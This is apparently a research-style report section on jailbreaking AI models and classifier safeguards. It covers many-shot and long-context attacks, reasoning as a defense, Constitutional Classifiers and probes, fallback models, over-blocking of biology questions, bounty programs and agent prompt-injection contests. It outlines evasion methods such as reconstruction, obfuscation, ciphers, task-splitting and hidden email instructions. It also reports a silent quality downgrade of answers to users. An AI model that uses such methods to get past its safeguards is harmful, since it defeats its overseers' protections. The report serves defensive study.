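A more recent public contest shows that repeated attempts can succeed against stronger models even when each attempt rarely works. Contestants used prompt injection to try to make AI agents carry out 37 forbidden behaviors. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that they succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, yet produced 13 of the 37 behaviors at least once. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and produced all 37. If contestants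 had spread their attempts on Opus 4.5 evenly across the behaviors, and each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have produced about 30 behaviors. The lower actual number suggests that the successes were concentrated on the behaviors that were easier to produce, as in the invented table.

### More reasoning as a defense

Defenders can use more computation too. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers can let them do so for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI varied the amount of reasoning in two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them specifically against the attacks.

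The clearest results came from arithmetic. The researchers told the model to ignore a marked block of text, then filled the block with examples meant to elicit a wrong answer, such as 42 for every sum. More examples made the attack stronger, as Anil and colleagues would predict. But for any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also improved resistance to a set of 35 known jailbreaks.

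Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
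| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level doubled the effort needed to find a jailbreak. This is a useful gain, but the model remained quite vulnerable. The middle three levels required almost the same effort, and 20 prompts per level is a small sample.

Extra reasoning did not help in every case. When the researchers reworded a set of misuse requests, a many-shot attack succeeded up to 25% of the time, and longer reasoning had no clear benefit. An automated attacker that revised its requests also succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. The attacker often removed any sign of harmful intent, and the model then gave general information that its policy may have allowed. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves open how much reasoning helps with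 dangerous requests that look innocent, which a capable attacker would send.

Reasoning also creates new targets. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini easier to attack by getting it to reason less. They also found that, at all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical ones, apparently because it got stuck in unproductive loops. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. If attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most in models that are already robust, so it works better as a supplement to safety training than as a replacement.

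Of the defenses in this section, reasoning best supports the alignment hypothesis. It made models harder to jailbreak even though it was a general improvement that nobody had designed for that purpose. This is close to the early hope that smarter models would recognize tricks. The support is limited because the gains were clearest where the rule was explicit and the right answer was a number.

### Long prompts on newer models

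Later work confirms that long prompts can weaken refusals, but the pattern is less regular when measured by success rate. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B when it measured the probability of harmful replies. *PANDAS* (2025), which measured success rate, reports that adding examples does not always make the attack more successful on open models released after it became public. The paper suggests that developers may have trained some of these models to resist prompts with particular numbers of examples.

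The examples in a many-shot prompt may not need to be harmful. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text and tested them mainly on Llama and Qwen models. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and on some models meaningless filler worked better. The length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples in it, though success often peaked early, fell, then rose again near the limit of the context window. These results came from prompts that also contained an instruction to misbehave. With a safe instruction, the models largely resisted until the window was nearly full. The attack therefore depended less on the examples than the original attack did, which may explain why their content mattered so little.

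In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) added long stretches of harmless text to 80 harmful requests. The success rate rose from 24% to 59% on a small Llama model but only from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about five more requests. An ordinary many-shot attack succeeded 50% of the time on Gemini. The researchers also found that an attacker with a large fixed compute budget can do better by lengthening the prompt than by making more attempts with a short one.

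Tests on models with very long context windows show no single trend. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on harmful tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. As the padding grew, GPT-4.1-nano, which has a million-token window, went from refusing about 5% of tasks to refusing 40%. Grok 4 Fast, which has a two-million-token window, started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The paper gives Grok's final rate as about 10% in its summary but as half the starting rate in its results section. GPT-5, which has a 400,000-token window, refused at a consistently high rate.

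Grok 4 Fast's falling refusal rate did not make it more useful to an attacker, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks also fell by about half. These models' poor handling of long prompts gave some accidental protection. That protection will disappear as developers improve long-context performance, so safety tests at full context length will matter more.

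There is less public evidence about the leading models of 2026. Franco tried six fixed methods, including planted examples, on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Pooled across all six, the attacks almost never worked, but that result does not show what happens as the number of examples grows. Adversa AI, which sells AI security testing, claims that an attack using only a few examples succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-5.4 after never succeeding on the older GPT-5. If this is right, a newer model can be less resistant to this class of attack than its predecessor, even when the prompt is short.

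### Do classifiers and rate limits cut the curve short?

A classifier should easily spot a prompt containing hundreds of harmful exchanges, but harmful content buried in harmless text is harder to detect. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers on inputs padded with harmless material. WildGuard caught 86% of harmful inputs at about 250 tokens and 0.1% at 32,000, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%. Detection declined partly because the harmful content made up a smaller share of the input and partly because the input was longer. These are not the classifiers that guard Claude or ChatGPT, but 32,000 tokens is a small fraction of a modern context window. A classifier that reads the model's reply should be less affected, since a long prompt need not produce a long reply.

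A classifier helps against repeated attempts by making each one less likely to succeed. Suppose a modified request gets past the model 1% of the time and past the classifier 1% of the time, and the two fail independently. Both fail on one attempt in 10,000, so the attacker needs about a hundred times as many attempts as without the classifier. In practice the gain may be smaller, because a disguise that gets past one may also get past the other.

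Hughes and colleagues did not test rate limits or account bans, so the effects given here are calculated from their curve. A limit on speed alone does little, because an attacker held to ten attempts a minute can still make 10,000 in about 17 hours. A limit on total attempts does more. Stopping the attacker after 100 attempts would have reduced success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78% to 41%. The reduction is largest for the hardest requests, such as the last group in the invented table, where success would fall from 63% to 1%.

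Attackers can reduce the number of attempts they need by making each one more likely to succeed. Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt with 100 harmful examples, used by itself, worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with repeated sampling, it cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

Bans make repeated attempts harder because a failed attempt can lose the attacker an account. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of ending in a ban, an account succeeds before its ban about 2% of the time, so the attacker needs around 50 accounts per answer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) warns that, with millions of interactions a day, even single-digit success rates would yield a steady stream of harmful answers for anyone willing to keep trying, but this holds only if the developer lets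 them continue.

More attempts do not fully replace skill. Timm and colleagues found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when experts guided the search as when a program combined techniques at random. Neither approach found any on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

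## How do classifier-based safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two models on which FAR.AI's searches found no universal jailbreak, uses classifiers as well as refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists classifiers against chemical and biological misuse as standard on all the company's recent frontier models. Sharma and colleagues published the design, called Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025. Earlier general moderation tools had done little to stop jailbreaks when Shen and colleagues tried them. Sharma and colleagues built filters for one narrow field and trained them on disguised requests as well as plain ones.

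### Training a filter from written rules

The process starts with a list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that names the kinds of content the filter should block and the kinds it should allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted list includes common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one, because a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry would probably learn to block all chemistry.

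A version of Claude without refusal training then writes requests in every category and answers to them. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and inserting them into known jailbreaks. They also have a model use descriptions of jailbreak techniques to write new attacks, including long prompts and conversations that build up over several turns. Contractors supply ordinary harmless questions. When a new threat appears, the team can add a category to the constitution and generate new data without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

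The researchers use this data to fine-tune two language models, meaning they train existing models further for one task. One becomes the input classifier, which scores the user's prompt. It also learns to block prompts meant to set up a code with the protected model or get that model to disguise its reply.

The output classifier scores the reply while the model is still writing it. Chat products show text as it is generated, so a filter that waited for the full reply would either delay every answer or act too late. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates run 0.02, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70, the user sees only the first three tokens. Software errors can delay the cutoff. During Anthropic's first bounty, an implementation error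 let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

### What the first generation blocked

To test an improved version of the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts for ten questions about chemical weapons, including many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get around classifiers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. No single technique got answers to all ten questions. Of the prompts, 5,681 used techniques that the researchers had left out of the classifiers' training data, so the result does not depend on the classifiers having been trained on the same techniques.

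Both conditions used the same underlying model, so the filters account for the whole difference. This is some of the cleanest evidence for the engineering hypothesis, although it covers only one subject.

In a separate test of each layer's contribution, Sharma and colleagues replayed the sample of bounty prompts that had succeeded 14% of the time against refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. These were the prototype classifiers, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so some of the added security came from refusing a large share of all requests.

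The improved version was far less obstructive. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The increase was larger for people asking about chemistry. The improved version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Broader coverage raised the false-positive rate, which was about 1.74% when the researchers applied the improved method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

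The trained classifiers also worked better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet given written directions for spotting harmful content. The researchers tested the prompted model with and without step-by-step reasoning or 32 worked examples, and every version let more attacks through, refused more harmless traffic and cost more to run.

The 4.4% figure may make the safeguards look slightly more effective than they are, because the researchers used their own jailbreak dataset to help set the blocking thresholds. The figure also comes from static attacks. People who could adapt their attacks did better, as the universal jailbreak from Anthropic's public demonstration shows.

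### Judging the question and the answer together

Later attackers exploited the separation between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as a computer program, and has the model reassemble them. The input classifier receives only harmless-looking pieces. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The answer looks like a recipe to the output classifier, which does not receive the prompt containing the key to the code.

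These disguises make the model less useful to the attacker because they reduce its accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32% under two attacks of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues found this drop only slightly reassuring, since the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

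The second generation replaces the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the reply in small batches alongside the prompt. Seeing both helps it catch disguised terms, such as food flavorings in a recipe that the prompt has defined as reagents. It also helps against reconstruction, because the model often reassembles the hidden question at the start of its reply. The researchers needed no new training, because their existing input classifier already worked when given both the prompt and the reply. The exchange classifier more than halved the rate at which human red-teamers found serious weaknesses, but it increased the filters' computation by 50%.

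### Cheaper screening

To reduce that overhead, Cunningham and colleagues arranged classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. Because the first classifier only passes exchanges on, it can flag many harmless ones without annoying users.

If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about a third of a unit and passes about 10% of traffic to the large one. The average is then 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The first stage uses over three-quarters of that, so it is the obvious place to save more. In practice, the researchers cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4, and more than half of the improvement came from newer models and more efficient software.

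They then replaced the small classifier with a probe. As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and written so far. A probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers at each token and converts it into a probability:

*probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter classifier would take about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

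Two adjustments made the probe usable on a reply in progress. The first averages its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word does not raise an alarm. The second gives the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. Without this weighting, if two conversations opened with the same innocent chemistry question and only one turned harmful, training would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 on the shared opening, because the labels describe whole conversations. With it, the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty, but is still penalized heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

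On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through fewer attacks than the smaller of the two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers.

The final system screens all traffic with a probe and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It then combines the probe's and classifier's scores with nearly equal weight. The table compares the four designs.

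| System | Computing cost, first-generation design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the safeguards add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system on an earlier model. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is true only against the 0.38% reported in 2025. The rate is about a third lower than that of the first-generation design in the table, and the two middle systems refused less than the final one. The saving in computing is much better supported than the improvement in refusals. However, 0.05% may overstate the false positives, since the researchers counted every flagged query and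 some were presumably harmful.

OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a fast topic filter that checks, for example, whether content relates to biology and triggers a more compute-intensive classifier only if it does. Anthropic designed its first stage to look for jailbreak attempts. A topic filter escalates more harmless traffic, because most questions about biology are harmless, but an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intent. Anthropic may be moving toward topic filtering. Its probe for Fable 5 escalated cyber traffic that looked suspicious, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released that September, says the probe escalates anything it flags as "cyber related".

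### Falling back to a weaker model

The classifiers on Fable 5 cover much more than the weapons filters of 2025 did. They flag cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, and work on building frontier language models. Filters this broad catch a lot of legitimate work, and refusing all of it would have made the model very frustrating to use.

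Anthropic responded by sending flagged requests to a less capable model. In the company's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 handles the request and the user sees a notice. For developers who connect to Fable 5 directly, the default is a block with a reason, but they can opt in to the fallback. At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That figure is hard to compare with 0.05% of queries, because a session can include many queries. At 0.05% per query, a session would reach a 5% chance of being flagged after about a hundred queries. Some coding sessions are that long, but most chats are shorter.

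With fallback, a user whose request is wrongly blocked still gets a good answer from Opus 4.8, so the developer can block more aggressively. An attacker whose request is blocked gets only what Opus 4.8 would provide. Fallback doesn't protect against a jailbreak that gets past the classifier, because Fable 5 then answers the request.

When users asked about building frontier language models, Anthropic at first made Fable 5's answers worse without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a backlash so strong that the company switched to a visible fallback within days.

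### The safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Anthropic deliberately set this threshold low for Fable 5, so the system also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and says it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

Suppose 100,000 requests reach a model and 100 of them are harmful. These invented figures show what happens as the developer lowers the threshold:

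| Block at a score of | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 100 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5,000 | 98% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 60 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 stops only four more harmful requests and blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or 1,000 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request could do. It could be worthwhile for requests about biological weapons, but not for requests that could do little harm.

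The margin also helps against jailbreaks. If a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 0.6 to 0.3, the request gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2. With the lower threshold, a mild disguise may achieve only a minor jailbreak, which stays inside the margin. Anthropic interprets the jailbreaks of Fable 5 that people had reported by the end of June 2026 in this way.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, even though security professionals do the latter every day. They also block many low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as a safety margin. They should allow benign work, such as debugging and installing patches, so any block there is a false positive.

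### The cost to ordinary users

False positives were most common in biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by a pseudonymous author, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 in June 2026. The safeguards blocked 43 of them: all 15 on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. They blocked none of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

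Much of this blocking was intentional, though the author calls it a misfire. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months. The higher rate for school biology than for virology is harder to explain, but with 15 questions each, it could be chance.

Other users had similar experiences. A writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the weaker model, although the same question soon worked normally. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

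The filters also made the model harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 93% to 56%, and its rank from second to 94th. On a set of tasks for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those sent to Opus 4.8. Evaluators have to leave the safeguards on to measure the model the public can use, but those scores go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier.

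In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and that flagged requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5. A more accurate classifier can reduce false positives without letting more harmful content through, whereas raising the threshold alone cannot. Anthropic's announcement says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research but gives no miss rates, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from a looser boundary.

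False positives can also increase after launch. In June, Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier to stop one reported bypass. The classifier blocked that technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding. By September, Anthropic reported fewer false positives on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 at launch, though still more than on Opus 5. It had kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. If this pattern continues, each gain in dangerous capability will push developers toward wider margins, and they will need better classifiers to limit the added false positives.

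### Limits of filtering

A classifier covers only the subjects in its constitution. For example, Fable 5's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud, game cheating or cryptocurrency theft, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some neighboring topics. This helps explain why Fable 5 did no better than Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, on a broad test of plainly harmful requests. A low jailbreak success rate for chemical weapons therefore doesn't show how well the same product handles scams.

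Within a subject that a classifier covers, the same request can come from a researcher or an attacker. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Even with more training, a classifier can't distinguish two people who type the same words for different reasons. Developers can look for features of requests that tend to separate researchers from attackers. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities but not compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Developers can also check who is asking, as Anthropic does by giving vetted biologists and security teams access to models with fewer filters.

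Attackers can also break a forbidden project into permitted requests. Red-teamers working on Fable 5.1 split tasks into requests for fixes, tests and explanations, all of which Anthropic's policy allows. They did not get a complete working exploit this way, but a filter that scores one exchange at a time cannot easily detect when several harmless answers combine into something harmful. To catch attacks spread across many requests, Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

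The hardest limit, which Wei and colleagues identified in 2023, is that a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode. Small classifiers are the most exposed. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones resisted jailbreaks better, and the larger input classifiers also coped better with unfamiliar attacks. Using a smaller classifier to save money can therefore weaken the filter. A cascade reduces this problem by sending suspicious cases to a stronger classifier, but attacks that the first stage misses never reach it.

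Probes partly avoid this problem because they use the protected model's internal activations. If the model has decoded a hidden question well enough to answer it, those activations should contain some trace of the question's meaning. Anthropic argues that they are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's final output. That is plausible, but the detailed comparison of probes with other classifiers used a fixed set of old attacks, so it provides little evidence of how probes would perform against an attacker who adapts to them. Linear probes are also limited to patterns that a weighted sum of the activations can detect.

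If probes prove reliable, they will make it harder to choose between the alignment and engineering hypotheses. A model that understands more could give its probe a clearer signal, so resistance might rise with the model's abilities even if the model did not become more likely to refuse.

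## What have bounty programs and public challenges found?

AI companies offer bounties for jailbreaks because a fixed set of old attacks cannot show how well a classifier resists people who adapt to it. They borrowed the idea from software security, where companies pay outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting flaws. Most jailbreak bounties ask for one method that gets a model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions, usually about biological or chemical weapons.

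### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic ran its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in 2024 through HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, choosing them for their free time, experience and ethical judgment. Over two months, participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by the prototype classifiers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the report answered.

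Anthropic told participants how the safeguards were arranged. For most of the program, it also let them revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, but none answered all ten. When the researchers required detail similar to an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

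More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest. Because a universal jailbreak has to get the model to answer every question, whether a program finds one can depend on how hard its hardest question is.

Some of the best reports gained points simply by being long, and most of the others reworded the questions to sound harmless. None of the best reports succeeded with many-shot prompts or other well-known universal jailbreaks, which don't disguise the harmful request. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. If so, even the partial successes were less useful to an attacker than one would expect from their scores. The result also applies to a prototype that refused too many ordinary requests to be sold.

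### The public demo of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demo had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic reports that its jailbreak challenge had 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same numbers of participants and chats but no hours, so the estimate of hours comes only from Anthropic. It implies about 80 chats an hour, which is plausible. The number of participants may leave out people who failed the first level, because Anthropic's chart shows all 339 passing it.

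Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. A team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a method that Anthropic judged universal. Hunter Senft-Grupp's method was borderline, partly because it had to supply pieces of the answer to the last question. The other two entrants used separate jailbreaks for different questions. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000, including $25,000 beyond the announced prizes.

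The most successful techniques were ciphers, role-play, innocent substitutes for alarming words, and prompt injection. Most were familiar from 2023, but people now needed days to make them work.

Jailbreaking the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and patch weaknesses. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that fixing its faults would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes.

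### Anthropic's later programs

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated, unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The invitation-only program ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved participants to a new program on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had found universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on social media and other public sites.

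Anthropic's announcement contains no results, but Cunningham and colleagues later published figures for bounties on these models. The top prizes were $25,000 to $35,000, and the figures probably include both programs. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The researchers classed any attack that drew answers to more than five as a high-risk vulnerability.

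The older design, with separate input and output classifiers, did worst. In 695,000 queries, participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of which got the model to answer all eight questions. Those four took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the finders' estimates. In 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together, participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities. One got the model to answer all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

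Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system, which uses less compute, over 569,000 queries. None of these let them get answers to every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In the final design, which adds a probe of the model's internal activations, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak over 198,000 queries and about 1,736 hours.

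Participants found about a quarter as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query in the final design as in the oldest, but the counts are small. At the oldest design's rates, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would yield 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. The bounty therefore provides some evidence that the final design is stronger, but it could easily have missed a universal jailbreak even if the final design were no stronger.

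Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions for the last two designs, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and moved more of the reward to attacks that answered every question. The new questions could have made the task harder or easier, but the other changes should have helped participants find universal jailbreaks. That makes the low count for the final design somewhat more impressive.

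Anthropic now runs a permanent bounty program focused on biological threats, alongside separate efforts such as the 2026 bounty on safeguards like those of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and gives participants free access to the latest model and its classifiers. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to describe any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The program description includes no count of jailbreaks found.

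### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar programs since July 2025. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for the user. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a new chat each time, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts.

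That September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes but required the winning prompt to avoid triggering moderation. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five biology questions and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and private, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the prize to $50,000.

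OpenAI does not say in any of these four announcements whether anyone has won. Participants cannot say either, because they too sign non-disclosure agreements. The account of jailbreak testing in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers automated attacks, hired red-teamers and AISI's tests, but gives no bounty results. OpenAI might have offered the larger prize because nobody had won the smaller one, or because somebody had and it wanted more reports. These bounties may have helped OpenAI fix weaknesses, but without published results they are not evidence that its models are hard to jailbreak.

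### Contests to attack AI agents

Public contests have increasingly focused on AI agents, and these contests test a partly different weakness from biology bounties. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file. In a biology bounty, the user is the attacker, and a classifier can look for the forbidden answer because the answer is itself dangerous.

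The action an attacker wants may look ordinary. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, hidden text in a marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A filter for weapons knowledge would not flag this. The attack works because the model fails to distinguish its user's instructions from text it should only read, and a model could have this weakness even if it refuses harmful biology questions very reliably.

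Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large public challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

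The contest also allowed direct attacks, in which the user tries to make the agent break its rules. These are closer to ordinary jailbreaks than indirect attacks, which hide the instruction in outside material. Measured by session rather than by attempt, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. The gap was smaller for prohibited content such as malicious code and scams, at 4.8% against 15.9%.

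Many of the attacks were reusable. The researchers selected strong ones and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. One fill-in-the-blank template worked for 58% of the target behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Both rates are below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, but the template was a single message with no further adaptation.

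Gray Swan's follow-up contest drew 464 people, who made 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a $40,000 prize pool. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%) and again broke every model. Most attacks now also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, so this rate is not comparable with the 3.4% from the first contest. But participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, information that real attackers often lack.

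In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched Arena, the website that hosts these contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the opening contest offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that some Chinese open models failed within minutes in the first Arena contest, in September 2024. He said models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day, and that developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

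### The programs side by side

The table lists the maximum prize for a single universal jailbreak, except for the agent contests, where it lists the total prize money for all winners.

| Program | Target | Prize | Known effort | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
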